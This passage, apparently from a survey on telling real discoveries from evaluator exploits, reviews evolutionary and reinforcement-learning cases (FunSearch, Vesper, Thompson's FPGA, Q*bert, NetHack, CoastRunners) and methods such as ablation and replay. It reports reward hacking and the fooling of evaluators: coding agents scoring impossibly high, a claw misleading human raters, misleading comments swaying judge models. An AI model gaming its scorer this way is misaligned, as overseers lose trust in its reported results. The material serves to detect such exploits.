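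They then guessed that larger sets with this kind of symmetry existed, and told FunSearch to look only for those, which made the search much smaller. With four groups and three rotations of each, accepting one string of length 12 brings in up to 3⁴, or 81, strings. FunSearch found a full-size set of 3,003 strings of length 15, and a partial set of 237,984 strings of length 24 that raised the lower bound to 2.2202. *X-evolve* (2025) used the same symmetry for strings of length 27 and reached 2.2203. The best upper bound that Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite is 2.756, so the true value may still be well above 2.2203.

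The explanation of Krcah's creatures also predicts that a taller pole will score higher, but that prediction is about the scoring rule and is useless to anyone who wants a creature that jumps. Researchers could use the symmetry to predict mathematical objects that nobody had seen, and anyone can check those objects without FunSearch or its evaluator. Predictions that hold up without the evaluator are good evidence that a result is genuine, because the explanation of an exploit only predicts how the flawed evaluator will behave.

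Reading the code also helped with a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which only 4 of 140 runs found. The function's priorities depended on whether a point's entry at a given position matched its entry at the same position counted from the end. The team used this pattern to write out a construction by hand.

A list of 237,984 strings would have been much harder to learn from than the few lines of code that generate them. FunSearch also encourages short programs by picking the shorter ones more often as starting points for new programs when several have the same scores.

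### Code that experts could read but not explain

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch found rules that used fewer bins than best fit, and the team wrote that its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested this claim by trying to explain two of the rules.

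They managed to explain one rule from its code, which was written for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of size 150. The code was a long chain of if-statements, ten lines of which never affected the outcome. The rule puts an item into a bin if that leaves a gap of 7 or less. Otherwise it puts the item into a bin that will have more than 21 left, opening a new one if necessary. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15, for example, could never be filled.

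The other rule was shorter but much harder to understand. One line subtracted the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score, and Herrmann and Pallez could not work out its effect by reading the code. They had to watch the rule run, much as Krcah had to watch his creatures. They gave it 50,000 items and compared its choices, item by item, with those of a simpler rule. The rule avoided leaving gaps smaller than about 20, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code.

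They used the two explanations to build a simple rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for gaps small enough to accept and one for gaps large enough to be useful later. With suitable thresholds, versions of this rule beat FunSearch's two rules by 0.71% and 0.12% on the kinds of items those rules had evolved for. It also worked on other ranges of sizes, where FunSearch's rules did badly. The explanation implies that leaving large gaps helps only if enough items arrive to fill them, and the first FunSearch rule did do worse than best fit when there were fewer than 90 items.

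Herrmann and Pallez conclude that FunSearch's bin packing results don't amount to a mathematical discovery, partly because they found no earlier work on these particular distributions of sizes. That is a fair objection to the importance of the results, but the rules were not exploits, because they did use fewer bins.

### A second agent that reads every program

A long search can produce thousands of programs, far more than people can read. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which coding agents write and improve programs and an evaluator scores them. Another AI agent reads each program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't use suspected exploits as parents of new programs.

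The researchers tested Vesper on the 26-circle packing problem, with two runs of each set-up. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reader flagged 7.8% of them in one set-up and 16.6% in another where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs by a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without the reader, the stronger model's programs reached scores above 10 billion, although the proven limit is about 2.88. The weaker model's best score without the reader was a believable 2.63598, which suggests that the reader hadn't overlooked large exploits.

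Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but their evidence comes from two models on one task. It is also unclear whether the reader helps. After the team discarded all scores above 3, the stronger model's best valid packing scored 2.63599 with or without the reader. The weaker model did slightly worse with the reader, perhaps because reading used part of a fixed budget.

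Circle packing also hardly needs a reader, because a simple program can check the result. A reader should be more useful where no such test exists, or where an exploit adds only a little to the score. The team didn't measure how many of the flagged programs were exploits, so some may have been false alarms.

### Fooling the observer

Inspection becomes less reliable when the observer's opinion decides which candidates survive. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot claw to grasp objects. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

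Krcah also watched his creatures, but nobody had watched them while they evolved, so they had not evolved to look like good jumpers. Christiano's viewers judged the behaviour during training, so training favoured whatever looked right from a single angle. A second camera not used in training would have exposed the trick.

The same thing can happen when the observer is a language model. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system built to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. One model wrote puzzles meant to require particular skills, and another labelled each puzzle with the skills it required. In early experiments, the writer often produced simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed the requested skills. The labeller based its labels on those descriptions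 and filed the puzzles under rare combinations of skills. ACES then often used them as examples for new puzzles, so the misleading descriptions spread.

Dharna and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the false claims were in comments at the top of the code. ACES started from only three puzzles and soon appeared to have filled most of its archive. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model write each description separately, without seeing which skills had been requested.

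A code comment can sway a judge model even when no optimizer has shaped the comment. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that adding the words "correct code" made judge models of the time more likely to accept wrong programs. Removing comments before a model reads the code is an easy precaution, but it won't help if the code itself is misleading. A reader like Vesper's is also part of the search, as Ofria's test environment was, so a separate reader should check the winning solution.

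### Solutions too complex to explain

If researchers accepted only results they could explain, they would reject some real ones. In many of the AlphaEvolve experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, the system evolved search programs, each meant to improve on the best construction so far. A record could come from a long chain of such programs, which the team found hard to interpret.

Researchers can check what the search found without understanding the search itself. The 512-point cap set contains 130,816 pairs of points, and for each pair exactly one other point in the grid would complete a line. A computer can confirm almost instantly that none of those points is in the set.

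An explanation matters more when the claim goes beyond the cases that someone has checked. Georgiev and colleagues also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that work for every size of a problem, and these were easier to read. One of them gave a construction for the finite field Kakeya problem. The AI system Deep Think proved that the construction always works, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, leaves mathematicians to interpret the constructions and supply the general argument.

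A neural network that controls a machine usually comes with no proof, but a partial explanation can still be useful. In Lausanne, the physicists could see the danger just from knowing which coils the controller used.

The exploits in this section have short explanations, such as the pole toppling over or the claw being in front of the object. These cases probably make exploits look simpler than they are, because researchers can only describe the exploits they have understood. So a result isn't necessarily less likely to be an exploit because experts have studied it for a long time and still can't explain it. It needs more tests before anyone accepts or rejects it.

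## Removing parts to see what a solution depends on

Researchers can find out what a solution depends on even when they cannot explain how it works. They disable one part, score the solution again, and see whether the score drops. Machine learning researchers call this an ablation, and biologists call it a lesion study.

The researcher first lists everything that could be contributing to the score. For a finished solution, the list includes its components, its inputs and whatever is nearby during the test. For a method that produces solutions, it includes code changes and training choices. The researcher disables each part alone, often by fixing its output at a constant value, and then disables parts in combination. The researcher needs to run each version enough times to tell a real drop in the score from noise.

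The last step is to compare how much the score drops after each removal with what the supposed explanation predicts. An exploit may keep its score when researchers remove something any real solution would need, or lose its score when they remove something that should be irrelevant. For example, if a GPU kernel still passes its correctness test after someone deletes the lines that do the arithmetic, the answer must be coming from somewhere else.

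### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with logic cells and connections that software can reconfigure (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with a steady 5 volts at its output for one and 0 volts for the other.

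The chip had a 64 × 64 grid of cells, but evolution could use only a 10 × 10 corner, with no clock or external components to measure time. Each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, at most 1/20,000 of one cycle of the higher tone. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played it two tones in ten half-second bursts in random order, and rewarded a large difference between its average output voltages for the two. Thompson calibrated the scoring so that a circuit that just copied its input would score zero. Before he did this, small measurement effects had trapped the search in such useless circuits. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

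Thompson then traced every path that led to the circuit's output and found that only about half of the cells and wires lay on one. To find which cells the circuit needed, a program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. The program released the cell if the score fell, left it clamped otherwise, and then tried another. In the end, the circuit needed only 32 cells to keep its score.

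Some of the cells that Thompson could not clamp without affecting the circuit had no path to the output. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, in the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, although its logic output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. He would have missed them if he had tested only the cells connected to the output in the wiring diagram.

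Thompson's program could also miss cells with weak effects. Clamping one such cell in the top-left corner could lower the score too little for the program to detect, but clamping all of them together had an obvious effect. Thompson had to check these cells himself, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

### How much the circuit depended on its chip

Thompson also tested the circuit at different temperatures. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C. He heated it to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones briefly pulsed to the wrong voltage. In his measurements, the circuit worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees and made occasional errors outside it. This is a milder dependence on temperature than that reported by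 Lehman and colleagues, who write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

The best circuit lost about 7% of its score when he moved its configuration to a different region of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked less well on a second, nominally identical chip.

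The result was a discovery by Thompson's own standard, because he wanted to see what evolution could do with the physical behaviour of silicon if nobody forced the cells to act as digital logic. The circuit did distinguish the tones, so it was not exploiting a flaw in the scoring. But it would be unfinished for an engineer who wanted a design for thousands of chips, because the evaluator had tested it on only one patch of one chip. Thompson recognized this problem and proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips, from different batches and at different temperatures.

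### An oscillator that was really a radio

A similar experiment produced the evolved circuit that picked up radio waves instead of generating a steady 25 kHz signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. He wanted an oscillator without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing.

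Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so in early trials the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But the scoring also favoured amplifiers, so a circuit could do well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits got both by using the board's printed tracks, attached to an open switch, as an input. Bird and Layzell found evidence for this sensitive input by bringing a hand close to the circuit. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose, stayed high while the hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed. A metal box that blocks radio waves would be a more direct test, since it should silence a radio but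 leave a real oscillator running.

Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because they needed it as a path to ground. In a simulation, the circuit worked when a resistor replaced the oscilloscope, which confirmed the explanation.

Removing a part can stop a solution from working even if the part contributed nothing to it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. After the computer reloaded their circuits, they worked with the iron on or off, as long as the computer set the switches in their original order. Unplugging the iron had slightly disturbed the power supply, which seems to have upset a particular starting condition the circuits needed, such as a stored charge.

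Bird and Layzell value the radio as a new kind of sensor that nobody had specified. They know of only one earlier device that built its own sensors in a comparable way, a dish of metal threads that Gordon Pask trained in the 1950s to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. But the radio was an exploit for Layzell's original purpose, because it would produce no signal far from a computer.

### Networks that ignored what they were eating

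Removing an input can show whether a solution uses the information it is supposed to use. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) studied whether neural networks forget less when they consist of separate modules. Simulated agents met the same objects several times and had to learn from rewards and punishments which ones were safe to eat. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible every generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks.

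According to Lehman and colleagues, some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so the networks could reverse their most recent reward and eat every second object without identifying it. The team fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

Little ablation was needed here because evolution had left the inputs unconnected. In a larger network with all its inputs connected, a researcher could find the same trick by hiding the objects' appearance, which would leave the score unchanged, and by shuffling their order, which would reduce it to about chance. Removing the reward signal would be less informative, because a network that was really learning would also fail without it.

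### Which change made PPO better

A method may produce a real improvement for a different reason than the one its inventors give. PPO and TRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that try to keep an agent's behaviour from changing too much in a single update. TRPO, the older of the two, uses an explicit constraint. PPO uses a simpler rule called clipping, which removes the incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set proportion. PPO got better results, which researchers widely credited to clipping.

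Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained nine smaller changes that were missing from the TRPO code they compared it with. They included rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The team tested all 16 on-off combinations of four of these changes, then trained both algorithms with and without such changes. The average rewards on three simulated robots were:

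| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the small changes | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with them | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Earlier work had in effect compared the last row with the first. On Hopper, those rows differ by 470 points, and the small changes alone give TRPO 423 of those points. On Humanoid, TRPO with the small changes beats PPO.

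The team also removed clipping from PPO and retuned the rest. The score rose slightly on Humanoid, to 831, but fell to 2,371 on Hopper and by 13%, to 2,867, on Walker2d. Clipping may still help on Walker2d, but overall it explains much less of PPO's advantage than researchers had thought.

The Walker2d results also show an interaction, meaning the effect of one part depends on whether another is present. Switching from TRPO to PPO lowers the reward by 56 points without the small changes but raises it by 242 with them, so no single number describes how much PPO's update rule contributes on this task.

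### Taking the evolution out of code evolution

Researchers have recently run similar tests on systems that use language models to evolve programs. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, replaced the evolutionary process with plain sampling, in which a model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the best. In a second version, the model also saw randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores.

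They compared both versions with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second version did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of these results may be due to luck.

Rewriting a problem mattered more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower values are better, all three methods improved the previous best from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers changed the formulation to cover a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. The second improvement was about 20 times as large as the first, and the researchers deserve most of the credit for it because they rewrote the problem.

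*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports the opposite result for another evolutionary system. When evolution was removed and the model saw the same starting program every time, results were worse on every problem tested. Those tests used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, whereas Gideoni and colleagues sampled from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker models may gain more from seeing earlier attempts, though neither experiment tested this.

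*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) used a language model to search for quantum error-correcting codes and, as a test, replaced it with an ordinary genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm found codes that could hold 1,037 qubits of information, summed over eight grid sizes, using 14,000 evaluations. The language model's codes could hold 704, using 213,000 evaluations. But a good code must also correct many errors. The genetic algorithm received no feedback on error correction, and the language model received feedback that was too optimistic. The comparison therefore shows only that the language model was unnecessary for finding codes with a high capacity.

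Researchers can also ablate individual programs from a search. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs and built a tool that can reload a program, remove components or retune its numerical constants, and score it again. If retuning a program from the middle of a run brings it up to the final score, the later changes to its structure were not needed to reach that score. Tuning constants was the most common kind of edit in these runs, but structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

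### Two parts that do the same job

Removing parts one at a time can miss a part that has a backup. Suppose one robot can find its way with either of two sensors, while another robot needs both:

| Working sensors | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90 | 90 |
| A only | 90 | 50 |
| B only | 90 | 50 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 |

Removing sensor A or sensor B alone doesn't change the first robot's score, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. A researcher who removed only one sensor at a time would wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't use them. In the second robot, removing either sensor lowers the score by 40 points, and so does removing both. Adding the two individual losses gives 80 points, twice what the pair contributes.

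One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. It gives each sensor 20 points in both robots. The total is now right, but the values don't distinguish the two robots, so it is better to report all four scores.

Redundancy can also hide exploits. If a program can get the correct answer from either leftover memory or a saved file, blocking only one of them leaves its score intact. A researcher who blocked each one separately might conclude that the program computes the answer itself.

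Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, because *n* parts have 2ⁿ combinations. Four parts have 16, but Thompson's 100 cells have about 10³⁰. Testing only pairs of cells would take 4,950 trials. Thompson's program avoided much of this work by leaving harmless clamps in place. If two cells did the same job, the program would clamp whichever it tried first, and the circuit would then need the other. Testing the cells in a different order could therefore leave a different set working.

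### Solutions that adapt to the loss

A solution that can keep learning may learn to work around the missing part. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm, evolved by David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen, in which a bug had disabled the main motor. Evolution took five times as long as before, but still produced an arm that could reach the target. The arm slowly turned its elbow away and then whipped it back, and the momentum turned the whole robot.

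In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open or close. The search found ways to hit a box so that the impact forced the fingers apart and left the box firmly in their grip.

These results show that a robot can do the tasks without the missing part, but they don't show that earlier solutions didn't use it. Researchers have to freeze an existing solution to find out what it uses, as in a perturbation test. To find out whether a training method needs a component, they should train again without it and retune the remaining settings. Engstrom and colleagues chose a new learning rate for each of their 16 combinations. Otherwise, a change might have looked essential only because the old learning rate suited it.

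### The Donkey Kong transistor

Researchers may learn little about how a system works even when they remove every part in turn. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a simulated processor from an early Atari console. Engineers fully understand this chip, so the two researchers could check their results against how it actually works.

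They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. In some cases only Donkey Kong stopped, which might suggest that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. The lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Brains are even harder to study this way, because it is difficult to isolate one function and because other regions can take over from a damaged one.

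Researchers can often tell whether a result is an exploit without fully understanding how it works. If an evolved oscillator stops oscillating inside a metal box, they can reject it without working out what any of its transistors do.

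## Bugs and new strategies in game-playing agents

Researchers may understand exactly how a game-playing agent got an unusually high score and still disagree about whether it cheated. Chess and Go had written rules long before anyone programmed them, so people can check a strange move against those rules. Most video games have no complete rulebook apart from their code. If an agent finds a series of joystick moves that adds a million points to its score, the code allows it, and in that sense the trick is legal.

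### Where a surprise can come from

Surprising behavior can come from any of four layers. The first is the intended rules, meaning what the designers wanted players to be able to do. The second is the game's engine, the code that carries out those rules, which may have bugs. The third is the emulator, a program that researchers usually use to run old console games on a modern computer, and which may imitate the console badly. The fourth is the wrapper, the code researchers add to turn a game into a training task by reading the score, handing out rewards and deciding when a game ends.

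To tell these apart, researchers can record the agent's inputs and replay them on other systems. If a trick works on the original console, the emulator isn't the cause. If it works in only one emulator, or one version of it, that emulator is the most likely cause. To test the wrapper, they can compare the rewards it gave with what happened in the game.

To tell a bug from an intended rule, researchers can ask the developers about the agent's trick, or find out whether human players already know it and regard it as a bug. They can also inspect the game's memory when the score jumps to see what changed. Replaying the inputs won't distinguish a bug from a rule, because both are part of the same code.

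### Two tricks in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played one game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network. In the pyramid game Q*bert, the method found two ways to keep scoring without moving on to the next level.

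In one case, an agent playing Q*bert waited until an enemy called Coily was right beside it and then jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, which earned points, and the agent repeated the trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but scored enough to win an extra one. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game failed to count the fall as a lost life. The trick may just be a clever use of the intended rules if the first account is right, but it depends on a bug if the second is. Reading the number of lives from the game's memory would show which account is correct.

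The Atari Compendium, a website that collects tips and bugs for Atari games, supports the second account. It lists an older bug in which a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, doesn't lose a life. The agent used a variant of this bug, jumping off to the left from a nearby block.

The other trick earned far more points. The agent finished the first level and then hopped around apparently at random. The next level didn't start, but the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points until the time limit of 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The exact score matters little, because the agent seemed likely to keep gaining points for as long as the game ran.

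Reporters and players soon tried to find out whether the bug was real. BBC News' *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, saying it "certainly doesn't look right". But other people had programmed the Atari version, and Davis said he didn't know its code and doubted that the arcade game would do the same. His surprise is therefore weak evidence about the Atari game.

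Many players suspected the emulator. In *ai beats qbert in all new way* (LS650, 2018), a discussion on an Atari forum, one player asked whether this was just "faulty emulation", but another remembered seeing the same thing once on a real console. In a second discussion, *qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018), a player said he had triggered the bug often enough to know that it wasn't a random hardware fault, but had usually died before he could exploit it. Both players posted their memories after the news came out and could be mistaken, but their accounts cast doubt on BBC News's report that no human player was believed to have found the tricks.

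According to the Atari Compendium, the first attempts to repeat the trick on a real cartridge or in the Stella emulator failed. People copied the exact moves, but a red Coily appeared, the glitch ended and the next round began normally. This could have led someone to blame the researchers' software, which used an old version of Stella. But the attempts had left out a slight pause before the first jump after the level ended. In April 2018, a player in mckafka99's discussion reported that the trick worked on his own console when he paused for a split second, which places the bug in the Atari game itself.

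A successful replay on original hardware is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because a failure may only mean the timing was slightly off. The agent often failed too. With the same network and slightly different starts, 22 of its 30 test games ended with low scores.

Two years later, a member of the forum proposed an explanation in LS650's discussion. The game stores the timer for the end-of-level bonus directly after a list of the falling objects' horizontal positions. If Coily moves one row too far down as the level ends, the game may keep writing his position over the timer. The timer then never reaches zero, so the bonus never stops. The poster hadn't tested this, but a simple test would be to watch the timer's value in memory during the glitch. If the explanation is right, that value should keep changing to Coily's position.

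### Faults in emulators and score readers

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has exploited a bug in a game or in the emulator running it. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) reports an agent that scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring rooms and collecting keys. The score fell to about 10,000 when actions were randomly repeated. According to the notes published with its code, *atari-reset*, the agent exploited "a flaw in the emulator" to make a key reappear. But a key could also reappear because of a bug in the original game, or because the designers wanted it to return after a while. Only a replay on a console could show that the emulator was at fault.

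*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a bug in the version of the game that comes with the Arcade Learning Environment. A player on its last life can't advance to the next level, though it can in the original game. The bug affected one version of Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising points in a game and explores from there. Because losing a life carried no penalty, its agents learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. This was a reasonable use of the game's rules, but because of the bug, agents that reached the end of the level on their last life, as they often did, got stuck there. The researchers worked around the bug by ending each game at the first death.

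They also found a fault that could hide a genuine achievement. When the score passes one million, the counter rolls over, and the Arcade Learning Environment treated this as a reward of minus one million. An algorithm would therefore have learned to avoid very high scores. No earlier agent had scored high enough to trigger the fault. After fixing it, the researchers found that Go-Explore could substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million.

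Some bugs stop a game from ending. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that agents got permanently stuck in BattleZone and, less often, in Yar's Revenge, and attributes this to the emulator. Even 20 hours of random actions earned no points and didn't end the game. The paper recommends stopping any game after five minutes without a reward. This rule would not stop the Q*bert glitch, which constantly earns points.

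Researchers can investigate such cases only if they have kept the right records. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a search method that saves snapshots of the game along its most successful routes. A researcher could load the snapshot from just before a suspicious jump in the score and examine what happens next. But the method discards the actions taken between snapshots, and someone would need those actions to repeat the trick on a real console.

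### Bugs in the engine and in the opponents

In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players train robots that evolve as the game is played. Lehman and colleagues report that players were encouraged to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. A little-known bug in Torque, the game's commercial engine, made this possible. After the team fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

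Blame is harder to assign in a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues describe. Two teams of agents played in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to block doorways, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls, which was the kind of inventiveness the researchers had hoped for. Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the researchers had let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that made the ramps pass through the wall.

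A different physics engine might well have stopped the vanishing ramps, which came from how the engine handled contact. Box surfing would probably survive a change of engine because it came from a rule about how agents move. To remove it, the researchers would have to let agents push themselves only when standing on the ground.

Sometimes the bug is in an opponent's program. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues report that one program, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

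On an infinite board, it is hard to say that such a move breaks the rules, but it shows no skill at getting five in a row. A program that stores the whole board would need about a trillion squares to include a move a million squares away in both directions. A program that stores only the occupied squares would need one extra entry, so the distant move would just waste a turn against it.

### Rewards that the wrapper got wrong

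Two exploits in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge came from code that researchers had added to the game StarCraft II. The benchmark consists of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. Dharna and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers rewarded agents for any damage to an enemy's health or shields. One type of enemy has shields that recover over time, so the agents left these enemies alive until their shields recovered, then attacked them again. If an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it at once earns 100 points for damage, but each extra round of waiting and attacking can earn another 50.

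In earlier experiments without this damage reward, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues saw their agents' results improve and thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area that the agents controlled. The wrapper then handed the units back to StarCraft II's built-in AI, which was quite good at fighting and won the battles. A log of which program gave each order would have revealed this. The team fixed the problem by changing what happened when units reached the boundary.

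Language models have helped agents find such gaps. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, one standard task is to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues gave a learning agent extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress, and the agent was recorded as completing the task an unprecedented 40% of the time. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent never went down to find the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mold, and began to hallucinate, which makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the wrapper that checked for success recorded one.

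Hallucination is an intended part of NetHack, so the fault was in the wrapper, which checked what a monster looked like instead of what it was. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made their agent better at exploring, and so more likely to find rare features of the game.

A Minecraft agent that OpenAI had first trained on videos of human players found a similar gap. If a player picks an item from the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use it, and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but the wrapper still rewarded the agent for it. Comparing the rewards with the game's own record of crafted items would reveal this trick without anyone watching the agent play.

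### Legal moves and the point of the game

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent exploited the scoring even though every layer of the system worked as designed. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and researchers at OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Dharna and colleagues recount how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. A replay on any computer would give the same result, so the problem is visible only when someone checks where the boat placed in the race.

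Tunnelling in Breakout passes that kind of test. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the best agents knock a hole in one side and send the ball through it, where it destroys many bricks from behind. The ball bounces as it normally does, and destroying bricks is what the player is supposed to do. The strategy is genuine even if an agent uses it unreliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found an agent that tunnelled in some games but quickly lost from other starting conditions.

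Human players can also test a strategy by adopting it, as they did after AlphaGo's move 37. Meta's agent Diplodocus played a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation. It often built up Germany as a naval power, although players traditionally rely on its army. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that this left Germany open to attack from France, but that most opponents didn't take the opportunity because they didn't see a German fleet as a threat. He now uses a milder version, but finds the full opening too risky. The opening doesn't rely on a bug, but it may become less effective as opponents learn how to respond.

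### What speedrunners and researchers want

Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, often welcome bugs. A run published by TASVideos, a website for speedruns made with software tools, completes the Atari game Adventure in under 30 seconds. The player pushes a key off the bottom of the screen into another room, passes through walls, and resets the console to jump back to the start without losing progress. The run's description lists these tricks as glitches and gives the goal as beating one level as fast as possible.

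Some people judged the Q*bert agent by the same standard. A commenter on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) called it "winning according to the rules as discovered by the AI". A software tester would also be pleased to find the bug. An overflow in Robert Feldt's aircraft simulator, for instance, led to early ideas about using evolution to test software.

Researchers measuring skill have good reason to exclude scores obtained by exploiting bugs, but not all of them did so in 2018. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) reports agents that exploited a previously unreported bug to score as much as 804,900, and excludes those games from its averages. Chrabaszcz and colleagues described the Q*bert bug but included the affected games, so their best network averaged 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050.

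If the eight high-scoring games had similar scores, those two figures imply that the other 22 averaged only a few thousand points. The best network from the rival method they tested averaged 12,775. So their network was far better at scoring points, but probably worse at playing Q*bert. Separate averages for games with and without the glitch would have made this clear.

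## Building the design to see whether it works

Players found out whether the Q*bert trick was real by repeating it on an original console. The equivalent test for a robot or an antenna is to build it. Researchers build selected designs from the search, measure the same quantity that the simulator scored, and compare the results. The difference between a design's simulated and real performance is called the reality gap.

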